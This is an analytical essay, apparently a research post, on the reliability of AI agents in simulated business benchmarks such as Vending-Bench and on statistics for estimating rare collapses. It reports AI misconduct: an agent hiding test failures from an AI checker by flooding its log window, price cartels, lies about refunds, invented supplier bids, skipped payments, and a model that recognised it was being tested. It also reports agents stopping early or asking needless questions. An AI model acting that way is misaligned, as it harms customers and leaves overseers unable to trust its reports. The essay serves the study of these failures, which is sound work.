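The system card gives one balance per setting and no measure of spread. An average of $2,992 could come from five runs that all ended near $3,000, or from two that ended at $7,000 and three at $320, and only the second pattern would suggest collapses.

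### How Opus 4.8 lost its money

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model kept working but ran the shop badly. Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it paid over $9,000 for a "membership". It also accepted about twice the prices that Opus 4.7 negotiated with suppliers, and it often left its machine mostly empty.

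Meanwhile, it rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and collected a dozen overlapping notes, including one called biz_state and another called BUSINESS_STATE. Andon Labs says these failures are very similar to those of much worse models.

The $9,000 is three times the average final balance at maximum effort, so the agent must have taken in a lot of money before giving that much away. If this was one of the five maximum-effort runs, the payment lowered their average final balance by at least $1,800, a little under a quarter of the gap between the two models. That estimate excludes anything the agent could have earned by spending the money on stock.

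Much of the rest could come from ordinary bad business decisions. An agent that pays $1 instead of 50 cents for a can it sells at $2 loses a third of its profit on every sale. Over a year this costs a lot, but the agent never breaks down.

### Why did more thinking make it worse?

The result surprised Andon Labs, so it reran Opus 4.8 at high effort instead of maximum, and the balance nearly doubled. It hypothesizes that the longer reasoning made the agent forget more. The harness can show the model only a limited amount of text, about 69,000 tokens according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. When the text, including the model's reasoning, reaches that limit, the harness compresses the agent's history, which loses some detail. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 produced about five times as many reasoning tokens as at high effort, which led to more than twice as many compressions.

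The duplicate notes fit this explanation, since an agent that has forgotten one file about the state of the business may well create another. But the rerun changed the amount of reasoning and the number of compressions together, so it's unclear which one hurt performance. Long reasoning could itself be harmful. In Vending-Bench Arena, a version where several agents compete for the same customers, Opus 4.8 priced a Coke well above its rivals' and refused to lower the price when sales stopped, reasoning about "premium positioning". A better test would keep reasoning effort at maximum and give the model a larger context window.

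Even if the hypothesis is right, it explains only part of the drop. Opus 4.7 at maximum effort used about as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.8 at high effort, but finished with $10,937, compared with $5,787 for Opus 4.8. Lowering Opus 4.8's effort to high therefore closes only about $2,800, or 35%, of the $7,945 gap.

Opus 4.7's balance was 37% higher at maximum effort than at high effort, but GLM 5.2 earned much less at maximum effort in E-Commerce Bench. An owner can't assume that paying for more reasoning will make an agent more dependable. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 defaults to high effort, so its worst result came from a setting that most users wouldn't have had. At high effort, it still earned 27% less than Opus 4.7.

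### The training that Anthropic removed

Anthropic offers a different explanation, which could account for much of the remaining gap. It had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in dealing with adversarial agents, then found that this training contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour. It left the training out of Opus 4.8, which then fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals. In a post listed by Backlist, Petersson agrees that the model handled adversarial agents poorly, among other failings.

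On the same benchmark, Andon Labs had seen Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and another Claude model, Mythos Preview, form price cartels, lie about paying refunds and use their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and Andon Labs found none of the deception or power-seeking.

This explanation fits the scams and the bad deals well. It less clearly explains why a model without this training would leave its machine empty or rewrite a note 100 times, and it doesn't account for the effect of reasoning effort. Both causes probably contributed, but Anthropic doesn't estimate how much of the drop came from the training.

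If Anthropic is right, a model's ability to run a shop reliably can depend on specific training that the developer may later remove for good reasons unrelated to shops. A newer model can then be less safe to leave alone with a business, even if it is more honest and more capable at nearly everything else. Anthropic says it is working on training that would restore the business skills without the dishonesty.

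### A smaller reversal on office tasks

Opus 4.8 also did slightly better than Opus 4.7 on average, but less consistently, on Toolathlon, the benchmark of 108 office and software tasks that Lee analysed. Anthropic ran each model three times on every task with its own harness:

| | Average success | At least one success in three | Three successes in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.0% | 54.6% | 28.7% |
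| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.8% | 66.7% | 47.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.3% | 66.7% | 52.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.9% | 67.6% | 48.1% |

The last column fell from 57 tasks for Opus 4.7 to 52 for Opus 4.8. A drop of five tasks could easily be luck, and the longer trend is more encouraging. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded every time on 53% of the tasks it managed at least once, compared with 79% for Opus 4.7 and 71% for Opus 4.8. Lee's figure for an earlier set of models was 36%, though with a different harness. From Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.8, the share of tasks with three successes rose by 68% and the average by 46%, so reliability on these tasks has risen faster than the average.

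About a quarter of the tasks are impossible as published, so a perfect agent would score only about 75% in every column.

### Fable 5 and Opus 5

Claude Fable 5 followed in June 2026 and also earned much less than Opus 4.7 at every effort level, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Lowering the effort made little difference this time, and all of its runs ended with roughly the same amount of money. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 originally named maximum effort as its best setting, but a correction two days later changed this to high effort.

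Fable 5's results were all low and close together, which suggests that it consistently runs this business worse. If a few collapses had pulled down a good average, some runs should have ended far above the others. The low average is therefore weak evidence about how often Fable 5 collapses, and if anything, the narrow spread suggests few collapses.

Anthropic says Fable 5 "stays focused across millions of tokens" in long tasks. The Vending-Bench result is consistent with that, because an agent can stay focused on a mediocre plan. In E-Commerce Bench, Fable 5 earned the second-most and never went bankrupt.

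Claude Opus 5 set a new record in July 2026, averaging $11,181.87 over five runs of the version of the test in which each agent runs its business alone. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) wrongly attribute this figure to the competitive version. TechFeed, summarising an article by RuntimeWire, lists the two tests separately. In the competition, GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

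Opus 5's record balance is only $245, or about 2%, higher than Opus 4.7's balance at maximum effort. It is almost four times Opus 4.8's balance at that setting, but 97% of that increase makes up for the drop from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

### From refusals to swindles

The 2025 agents typically misread a routine event and then stopped working or repeated themselves until the run ended. In most of the failures that Andon Labs describes in 2026, the agent instead keeps trading but lets others cheat it, or makes money in ways that its owner might not accept.

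Part of this change comes from the benchmark, because the original version gave agents far fewer chances to fall for a scam. Also, few early agents ever had $9,000 to lose. A 2025 model might have fallen for the same membership offer if it had got that far.

Some older habits have also survived in milder forms. Anthropic reports that people who tried Opus 4.8 before its release complained that it stopped early, asked unnecessary questions and told them to go to bed. An automated review of its training also found it retrying failed actions many times. Opus 5 seems to have had a similar problem. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi mentions a 24-hour study costing $10,000 in which the model wasted eight hours idling. He thinks it plausible that effort levels set too high were partly to blame. These reports don't show how often such problems occur, and an agent that pauses and then resumes has not collapsed.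 But an agent that stops to ask its owner a question could wait a long time if the owner is away.

One incident with Opus 4.8 is more worrying for anyone who wants software to supervise agents. Anthropic describes the model working as a coding agent under an automatic checker, itself a language model, which read the last 400 kilobytes of the agent's log and told it to keep going if tests appeared to be failing. Opus 4.8 read the script that produced this message and decided that the checker was wrong. It then stopped writing the word "failed" and produced enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the part of the log the checker read.

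In 2025, the vending agents answered their reminders with refusals and speeches that anyone reading the log would have noticed. An agent that edits what a checking program sees could hide a collapse from it. Anthropic calls such attempts very rare.

### Is a swindled agent a collapse?

Suppose an agent has $10,000, sends $9,000 to a fraudster, carries on with the rest and ends the year with $3,000. The $9,000 payment is hard to classify because the definition of a collapse matters more here than it did for the early failures. The table compares this imaginary run with the FBI run from 2025 and with a profitable agent that refuses to pay refunds.

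| | FBI run, ends at $476 | Scam victim, ends at $3,000 | Profitable agent, ignores refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went bankrupt | No | No | No |
| Ended with less than the initial $500 | Yes | No | No |
| Lost over half its money at some point | No | Yes | No |
| Stopped doing the job | Yes | No | No |
| Behaved unacceptably | Arguably | No | Yes |

Definitions of collapse based only on money contradict each other. A rule based on the starting money counts the FBI run, which lost $24, but not the loss of $9,000. A rule based on the largest fall in the balance does the reverse.

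A behavioural definition handles both runs better. The scam victim made a very expensive mistake, but it was still running the shop and could earn some of the money back, so its run was a poor result rather than a collapse. It would have been a collapse if the payment had ruined the business by leaving it unable to buy stock or pay the fee. An owner will still want to know how often an agent loses $9,000 at once, and can measure that separately with the expected shortfall.

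The mostly empty machine is harder to judge. Opus 4.8 kept rewriting its notes, and a monitor that counted tool calls would have recorded this as work. But an agent that stops restocking for the rest of the year has abandoned the part of the job that brings in money. A better monitor would check whether the agent keeps selling and restocking until the end. Andon Labs' list of Opus 4.8's failures doesn't include abandoning the shop altogether, so the fall in its balance is not by itself evidence that the model collapsed more often than Opus 4.7.

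### Good balances and bad conduct

Judging failure by conduct rather than earnings can reverse the ranking of two models. Opus 4.7 earned more than Opus 4.8 but deceived people more. In other business simulations, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If forming a cartel counts as a failure, Fable 5 failed more often, although an agent in a successful cartel may well earn more than an honest one.

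TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids and ignored refunds while setting the record. Agreements between agents were also unreliable. According to Vending Times, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price during the competition and soon sold below it.

These agents might behave better in a real shop, because the benchmark's instructions emphasise profit and in one run Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". But an owner would have no proof that they would behave better.

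Misconduct should be counted separately from collapses, much as Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from reliability. A collapse usually lowers the final balance, whereas an unpaid refund raises it. A real business would still owe the customer that money, so it could report record profits while its unpaid claims grew.

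## What five runs per model can and cannot show

A model that collapses in 10% of its runs has a 59% chance of completing five runs without a collapse (0.9^5 = 0.59). Most comparisons so far use five runs per model, and some use only three. Luck could have produced many of the published results, so someone can accept them all and still doubt that newer models collapse less often. Andon Labs seems cautious too. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reported in July 2026 that the researchers see Vending-Bench as a source of individual observations that don't provide enough evidence to compare models' reliability with confidence.

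### How high could the rate be after five clean runs?

If a model collapses with probability c in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a collapse is (1 − c)^n. Setting this to 5% for five runs gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − c)^5 = 0.05

c = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.45

A model with a collapse rate above 45% would have five clean runs less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 45% the one-sided 95% upper limit. It is the highest rate consistent with the five runs at that confidence level, not a best guess. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a note for medical researchers, points out that a formula of this kind works at any confidence level. At 50% confidence, the limit after five clean runs is 13%.

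For larger samples, c is about 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − c) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When c is small, ln(1 − c) is close to −c, so n × c is about 3.

| Runs without a collapse | Rule of three | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 63% |
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.1% | just under 5% |
| 299 | 1.0% | just under 1% |

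One collapse in five runs narrows down the rate even less. The two-sided 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 72%, which includes both a model that almost never collapses and one that collapses in most runs. If the true rate were 0.5%, there would be only a 2.5% chance of at least one collapse in five runs, and if it were 72%, there would be the same chance of no more than one. For two collapses in five, the interval is about 5% to 85%.

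Drug researchers have the same problem when a small trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long. For agents, how thoroughly researchers look for failures matters as much as the number and length of runs, because counting only bankruptcies would miss the failure in the FBI run.

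### Comparing an older model with a newer one

Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed in two of its five runs on the original Vending-Bench, and several later models failed in none. Fisher's exact test can show how easily luck would produce such a difference:

| | Collapsed | Did not collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 2 | 3 |
| Newer model | 0 | 5 |

If both models were equally likely to collapse, the two collapses would be equally likely to fall on any of the 45 possible pairs of the ten runs. In 20 of those pairs, 10 for each model, both runs belong to the same model. The chance of a split this lopsided in either direction is therefore 20/45, or 0.44. This is the p-value, which researchers conventionally want to be below 0.05 before they rule out luck.

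| Older model | Newer model | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.44 |
| 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.17 |
| 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.048 |
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.008 |
| 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.10 |

If the newer model never collapsed, the older one must have collapsed in at least four of its five runs for the p-value to fall below 0.05. In E-Commerce Bench, only the change from Qwen3.5-Plus to Qwen3.6-Plus meets that threshold, and only barely. For the Claude, GPT and Gemini models, the p-value is 0.44. The Qwen result is also weaker evidence because checking four companies gives four chances to find a low p-value.

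CEO-Bench ran each model three times, which is too few for a difference in bankruptcies between any two models to reach a p-value of 0.05. Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt in all three runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none, and even that difference, the largest possible, falls short.

The test also makes some apparent contradictions look less serious. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in two of three runs in CEO-Bench but in none of five in E-Commerce Bench. CEO-Bench is probably harder, but even if the model were equally likely to go bankrupt in both, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 11% of the time.

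Five runs per model are too few to detect most real improvements, so a high p-value doesn't show that two models are equally prone to collapse. If the true collapse rate fell from 20% to 5%, a comparison would give a p-value below 0.05 only about once in 190 tries. Even if the rate fell from 40% to zero, the test would detect the change only 9% of the time.

### Why the worst run gets worse with more runs

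Adding a run can lower a model's minimum but never raise it. If an agent never collapses and is equally likely to finish with any amount between $1,000 and $5,000, its expected minimum over n runs is $1,000 + $4,000/(n + 1). The table shows this expected minimum next to the chance that an agent with a 10% collapse rate collapses at least once in n runs.

| Runs | Expected minimum without collapses | Chance of at least one collapse at a 10% rate |
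|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,000 | 10% |
| 5 | $1,667 | 41% |
| 6 | $1,571 | 47% |
| 20 | $1,190 | 88% |
| 100 | $1,040 | almost 100% |

A tester who makes 100 runs will therefore report a much worse minimum than one who makes five, even if they test the same model. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Andon Labs ran three new models six times each in September 2026, while the leaderboard describes its figures as averages over five runs. The extra run doesn't bias the averages, but it would make a comparison of minimums slightly unfair to the new models. With the individual results, anyone could correct for this by averaging the minimums of every possible set of five runs.

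The same problem spoils the comparison with the human, whose single run ended at $844. A leaderboard that ranks by the worst run treats that result as the person's worst. If the person and a model with five runs were equally good, each of the six results would be equally likely to be the lowest, so the person would beat the model's worst run five times in six.

Six of the seven newer models listed earlier had minimums above the human's $844. This is impressive because a model only as good as the person would have all five of its runs beat the person's single run just one time in six. But all six comparisons use the same human run, so if the person was unlucky, every model looks better by comparison.

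### How many runs would be enough?

Showing with 95% confidence that a model's collapse rate is below 5% takes at least 59 runs with no collapses, and showing that it is below 1% takes at least 299. If one run collapses, the 5% claim needs 93 runs in total. Even a very dependable model can easily fail the 59-run test, because a model with a true collapse rate of 1% has a 45% chance of collapsing at least once in 59 runs.

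To compare two models, testers also have to choose the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference. A standard approximation for the number of runs per model is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two collapse rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05 and the 0.84 to a power of 80%. For a fall from 20% to 5%, the formula gives about 76 runs per model, or 152 in total. Fisher's test is stricter and needs roughly a dozen more for each.

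Comparing average scores takes fewer runs than comparing collapse rates, but often more than researchers do. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 programming tasks. The gap between an agent's best and worst score was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. Scores still varied with the model's sampling randomness set to zero. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain with 80% power would take nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point gain would take 36. Each of those runs produces 500 successes or failures, while a run of the vending business lasts a simulated year and produces only one result on whether the agent collapsed.

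Comparisons based on only a few runs often rank the weaker system first. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared coding agents that used the same model and found that, with three runs each, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible draws. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) found that nine papers on automatically improving an agent's harness reported a median gain of 3.4 points, and that confirming a gain of that size would take 5 to 23 runs per method, depending on the benchmark. Many benchmark papers don't report uncertainty. *FlyAOC* (2026) lists SWE-bench, GAIA and three other influential agent benchmarks that gave scores without confidence intervals or significance tests, and attributes this to the cost of running agents.

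### What 299 runs would cost

One run of Vending-Bench 2 produces 60 to 100 million output tokens on average, according to Andon Labs' leaderboard page. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $20 per million output tokens. At that price, a run costs $1,200 to $2,000, and 299 runs cost about $359,000 to $598,000. The text that the model reads costs extra.

Andon Labs' own figures are much lower: $476 in API fees for a simulated year with Opus 5.5, $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. At list price, $476 would buy fewer than 24 million output tokens, so the estimate of 60 to 100 million can't apply to Opus 5.5. A run has 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so that estimate would also require an average of at least 10,000 tokens per message, which seems high for tasks like ordering soda. The measured fees are probably a better guide to what a run costs.

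| What the runs could show | Runs | GPT-6 Sol, measured fees | Opus 5.5, measured fees | Opus 5.5, from the token figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate below 5%, if all are clean | 59 | $6,100 | $28,000 | $71,000–$118,000 |
| A fall from 20% to 5% | 152 | $15,800 | $72,000 | $182,000–$304,000 |
| Rate below 1%, if all are clean | 299 | $31,000 | $142,000 | $359,000–$598,000 |

(The middle row prices both models in the comparison at the same rate.)

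These sums would be a serious expense for a university group or a small company that tests every new release. A large AI developer could easily afford $28,000, and could afford even $142,000 for a model that it expects customers to leave in charge of their money. So cost explains why Andon Labs stops at five or six runs, but is a weaker excuse for the companies that sell the models. Someone would also have to check hundreds of transcripts for collapses that don't show up in the balance.

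More runs also can't correct for differences between the simulation and a real shop. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item from November, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 as a test and recalled details of the paper about it. When a supplier went out of business, the model suspected a trap, placed only small orders and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. It averaged $9,628, which put it twelfth on the leaderboard.

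An agent that orders this cautiously is less likely to go bankrupt. If the same model ordered more boldly in a real shop, 299 test runs without a bankruptcy would give a very precise estimate of its risk in the test but would understate its risk in the shop.

### What the dollar results add

The final amounts can show differences between models that a count of collapses misses, because the count treats a run that ended at $600 the same as one that ended at $6,000. GPT-4o averaged $335 over five runs on the original benchmark, with a minimum of $266. Those runs totalled about $1,675, so the best of them can't have ended above about $611, the amount left if the other four ended at the minimum. GPT-5's worst run ended at $2,690, so all five of its results beat all five of GPT-4o's. If the two models were equally good, one model's results would all beat the other's in only 2 of the 252 possible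 arrangements, a p-value of 0.008.

That makes luck a very unlikely explanation for the higher earnings. It doesn't show that GPT-5 collapses less often, because GPT-4o may have worked steadily in every run but managed the shop poorly.

The dollar amounts are better evidence about collapses when a model earns so much that an early failure would stand out. The Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard gives a ± figure next to each average without defining it. In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515 ± $1,074. The lowest of five numbers can be at most 1.79 standard deviations below their average. If the ± is a standard deviation, Astra's worst run ended above $13,500. If it is a standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by √5, the worst run could have ended as low as about $11,200, which is four times the ± figure below the average.

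| | Average and ± | Lowest possible run if ± is a standard deviation | Lowest possible run if ± is a standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 | $13,593 | $11,219 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 | $7,436 | $2,806 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 ± $1,367 | $5,572 | $2,550 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 ± $1,346 | $5,116 | $2,140 |

The same calculation for the rest of the top ten gives no figure lower than GPT-5.5's, so on either reading all fifty runs ended above $2,100. None of these agents can have gone bankrupt or given up in the first weeks. At least for the leading models, this supports Backlund's remark that newer models always survive the year. However, two of the ten, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, went bankrupt in E-Commerce Bench.

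For one company, the contrast between generations is very clear. Andon Labs reports that Grok 4.3 averaged $35 over five runs. Unless some balances were negative, no run can have ended above $175, so every run lost at least 65% of the starting money. Grok 4.6 averaged $9,047 ± $1,604, so its worst run ended above $2,600 even if the ± is a standard error. None of Grok 4.6's five runs collapsed, while it seems likely that all five of Grok 4.3's did, though confirming that would take the transcripts.

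An agent could still have earned a few thousand dollars by the summer and then stopped working. Andon Labs says the best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year with "no signs of performance degradation", which makes this less likely. But steady tool use doesn't prove that an agent is still doing useful work, as Opus 4.8's constant note-writing showed.

The fifty runs also come from the top ten of 63 models. One failed run would have lowered a model's average and could have pushed it out of the top ten, so it would be wrong to apply the rule of three to these runs and conclude that newer models fail less than 6% of the time.

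The ± figures are a reason not to read too much into the ranking. Opus 5 leads Opus 4.7 by $245, far less than the ± of either model. Astra leads Opus 5 by $4,333, which is about four times the uncertainty in the gap if the ± is a standard deviation, but less than twice if it is a standard error. The ± is not defined on the leaderboard.

### Several companies at once

The case for luck is weakest when the bankruptcy counts from several companies are combined. In four E-Commerce Bench families, the oldest model went bankrupt at least twice and the newest never did. If nothing had changed between generations, the chance of all the bankruptcies landing on the older model would be 10/45 for each of the Claude, GPT and Gemini pairs, and 5/210 for the Qwen pair. The chance of all four together is:

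(10/45)³ × (5/210) = 0.00026

That is about 1 in 3,800. Doubling it to allow for the opposite pattern gives about 1 in 1,900. Families in which no model went bankrupt don't affect the result. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events*, a paper on medical statistics, makes the similar point that in drug trials, no adverse events in one group can be clear evidence of an effect if the other group had a moderate number.

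Across E-Commerce Bench as a whole, the newer models went bankrupt less often, and chance alone doesn't explain the difference. Better models may not be the only cause, because some of the pairs differed in reasoning effort or compared different product lines. For most individual companies, the published data can't separate improvement from luck.

All the runs also took place in the same simulated year, so they don't show how much the results would vary with other suppliers or a different market.

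The combined result is also much better evidence that the bankruptcy rate fell than of how low it now is. The eight later models had no bankruptcies in 40 runs, which puts the upper limit on their average rate at about 7%. At that limit, an owner with 100 shops could lose about seven a year to bankruptcy, and other kinds of collapse would add to the losses.

CEO-Bench gives much weaker support. In the same four-way comparison of Claude, GPT, Gemini and GLM, bankruptcies fell from 9 of 12 runs with the oldest models to 5 of 12 with the newest. The same method gives a one-sided probability of about 0.11. Most of the fall comes from Gemini, and none comes from Claude or GPT.

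## How to estimate a rare collapse from few runs

Five runs without a collapse can't rule out a collapse rate of 45% at 95% confidence, and most testers won't pay for the 299 clean runs needed to rule out a rate of 1%. Statisticians and engineers who study rare failures have several ways to learn more from a limited budget. Each uses information that a count of collapsed runs leaves out, and can give a badly wrong estimate if its main assumption is false.

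| Method | What testers need | Assumption most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Survival analysis | The day on which each run collapsed or ended | Runs that end early were no closer to collapse than the others |
| Branching from saved states | A saved copy of the simulation each time the agent forms a false belief | Every collapse begins with a false belief that testers can detect |
| Fault injection | Deliberate faults, and how often each occurs naturally | Testers have thought of every fault that matters |
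| Pooling | Results for related models | The models resemble each other |
| Extreme-value fits | Many results, including bad ones | The worst results continue the pattern of the merely bad ones |

### Counting days instead of runs

Survival analysis uses when a collapse happened as well as whether it did. For each run, testers record the day of the collapse or, if there was none, the last day they observed. Statisticians call a run without a collapse censored, because any collapse would have come after the observation ended.

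Testers usually estimate survival with a Kaplan-Meier curve. The curve starts at 100%, and on each day that a run collapses, they multiply the current value by the share of runs still under observation that survived that day.

Suppose testers start five year-long runs. One collapses on day 100, one stops on day 150 because the testers run out of money, one collapses on day 200, and two reach day 365. Four of the five runs survive day 100, so the survival curve falls to 0.8. Only three runs are still under observation by day 200, and two of them survive it, so the curve falls to 0.8 × 2/3, or 0.53. The estimated chance of a collapse within the year is therefore 47%. Counting the unfinished run as a success would give 40%, and dropping it would give 50%.

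This works only if the unfinished run was no more likely to collapse than the others. The original Vending-Bench ended each run after 2,000 messages, and an agent that sends a stream of panicked emails uses up its messages in fewer simulated days. Its run could end just before a collapse, and the curve would then understate the risk. A limit on simulated days avoids this problem.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies these curves to language models over 20 steps. It measures the time until an agent's first "claim", which ends the episode, and counts agents that never make one as censored at step 20. It also fits a regression that estimates the hazard at each step under different experimental conditions. The same calculation would work for a shop, with collapse as the event instead of a claim.

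For an agent that has not collapsed, the benefit depends on how long the owner wants to use it. Five years without a collapse is 1,825 days. If the daily risk of collapse is constant, its 95% upper limit is about 3/1,825, or 0.16%.

| Length of use | Upper limit on the chance of collapse |
|---|---|
| One week | 1.1% |
| 30 days | 4.8% |
| 90 days | 14% |
| One year | 45% |

The one-year limit is the same as the one from counting runs. Dividing each run into days adds no information about a full year, because the five runs still cover only five years.

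The 30-day figure also assumes a constant hazard. The limit for the first 30 days is 12.5% if the hazard falls over time (κ = 0.6 in the earlier Weibull curve) and 1.4% if it rises (κ = 1.5). If we assume nothing about how the hazard changes, the limit is also 45%, because each run provides only one observation of that period.

The runs also have to be independent. Zhao points out that runs launched together may share faulty infrastructure, which would make them succeed or fail together. He found no clear sign of this in METR's data, but his test would usually have missed a modest correlation. Testers can easily reduce the risk by starting runs on different days.

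### Continuing from the moment a false belief forms

False beliefs are much more common than collapses, so testers can study them with far fewer runs. Many of the early vending agents went wrong after misjudging a delivery date, but an agent can make that mistake and recover.

Evidence suggests that one error makes the next more likely. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), in software engineering, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Part of the difference may come from task difficulty, since wrong steps are more common on hard tasks.

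Testers can save the whole simulation whenever the agent forms a false belief, then restart it many times from that point. The share of restarted runs that collapse gives the risk per false belief, and ordinary runs show how many false beliefs to expect.

Suppose that five ordinary runs contain 20 such episodes, or four per run. Testers continue each saved state ten times, and 2 of the 200 continuations collapse. The risk is 1% per episode, so the risk per run is:

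1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9%

If the continuations were independent, the 95% interval would run from 0.12% to 3.6% per episode, or from about 0.5% to 13.5% per run. This is much narrower than the interval from five clean runs alone.

Branching saves money only if testers can stop the continuations early. If it takes 30 simulated days on average to see whether the agent recovers, 200 continuations take 6,000 days, or 16.4 years. Together with the five original runs, they would cost about $10,200 at the measured price of $476 per simulated year for Claude Opus 5.5. Without branching, testers would need about 51 complete runs to expect two collapses at a rate of 3.9%, which would cost $24,000. But if each continuation had to run for six months, branching would cost about $50,000. Testers who stop early also miss cases where an agent seems to recover but leaves the false belief in its notes, where it causes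 trouble months later.

### Why 200 continuations are not 200 observations

Continuations from one saved state share the same stock, notes and half-finished conversation with a supplier. If both collapses came from a single state, that state may have a collapse risk of around 20%, while the other 19 have almost none. Another five runs might include no states like it, or as many as three.

A common approximation for the effective number of observations is

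n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of continuations, m is the number from each state, and ρ is the correlation between continuations from the same state. With a correlation of 0.3, the 200 continuations are worth about 54 independent ones. With a correlation of 1, they are worth only 20. It is therefore better to continue many states a few times each than a few states many times.

Testers can also run more continuations from the states where the result is unclear. *RESCUE* (2026), which evaluates alarms for robots, starts with 4 continuations from each saved state and increases this to 16 for states close to its threshold for recovery. To estimate a collapse rate this way, testers should calculate the rate for each state and then average those rates, so that states with extra continuations don't count too heavily.

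### What happened when researchers tried it

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied 47 failed attempts by a coding agent to repair software. To find the step at which each attempt was lost, they restarted the agent from many points, running an average of 331 continuations per attempt. Because they chose only failed attempts, their results don't show how often the agent fails, but they do show two practical difficulties.

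The first is saving the state. Shen and colleagues replayed the agent's recorded commands and checked that each result matched the original. This worked for 70 of 94 attempts, and the rest produced output that changed each time. *RippleCP* (2026), another study of coding agents, saves files and the agent's visible history but not running processes or open tool sessions. It also couldn't control the model's random choices.

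A simulated shop should be easier to save, since its balance, stock and pending deliveries are data in a program. If another language model plays the suppliers, testers have to save that model's conversations too.

Deciding when to save is harder. Shen and colleagues asked four AI judges to mark the first mistake in each failed attempt. At about two thirds of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success did not drop, and only 7 of 162 labels identified the step where it dropped most. Two of the judges also found mistakes in 8 of 10 successful attempts. An AI judge looking for false beliefs in a shop would probably save many harmless moments and miss some dangerous ones.

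A business simulation can do better for simple facts, because it records the true stock and delivery dates and can compare them with what the agent writes. But this comparison wouldn't catch a breakdown in tool calls like o3-mini's, which could happen without any false belief about the business, so the 3.9% covers only one way an agent can collapse.

### Dividing the path into stages

Branching from a false belief is a simple form of multilevel splitting. This method replaces one very small probability with a product of larger ones, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains. *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026) traces the method to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris.

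Suppose 40% of runs include a false belief that lasts over a week. In 10% of those runs, the agent then stops ordering stock, and in 10% of those, it never starts again. The collapse rate by this route is 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.4%. Testers would expect only one such collapse in 250 complete runs, but they could estimate each stage's rate from a few hundred continuations. The continuations again share ancestors, so an unusual early state can distort the estimates for every later stage.

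Liu, Didier and colleagues tested a related method on generated text in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026). They begin with many partial texts of equal weight. At each checkpoint, they group the texts by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event, then copy texts in groups with few texts and drop some from crowded groups. They adjust the weights so each group's total stays the same. If a text with a weight of 0.01 becomes ten copies, each copy gets 0.001. At the end, they estimate the event's probability by adding up the weights of the texts that contain it.

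Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average no matter how they form the groups, but bad groups make it very noisy. In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about 12 times in a million. The best grouping was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Grouping by the toxicity of the text so far was only 38% as efficient as ordinary sampling, and random grouping was 18% as efficient.

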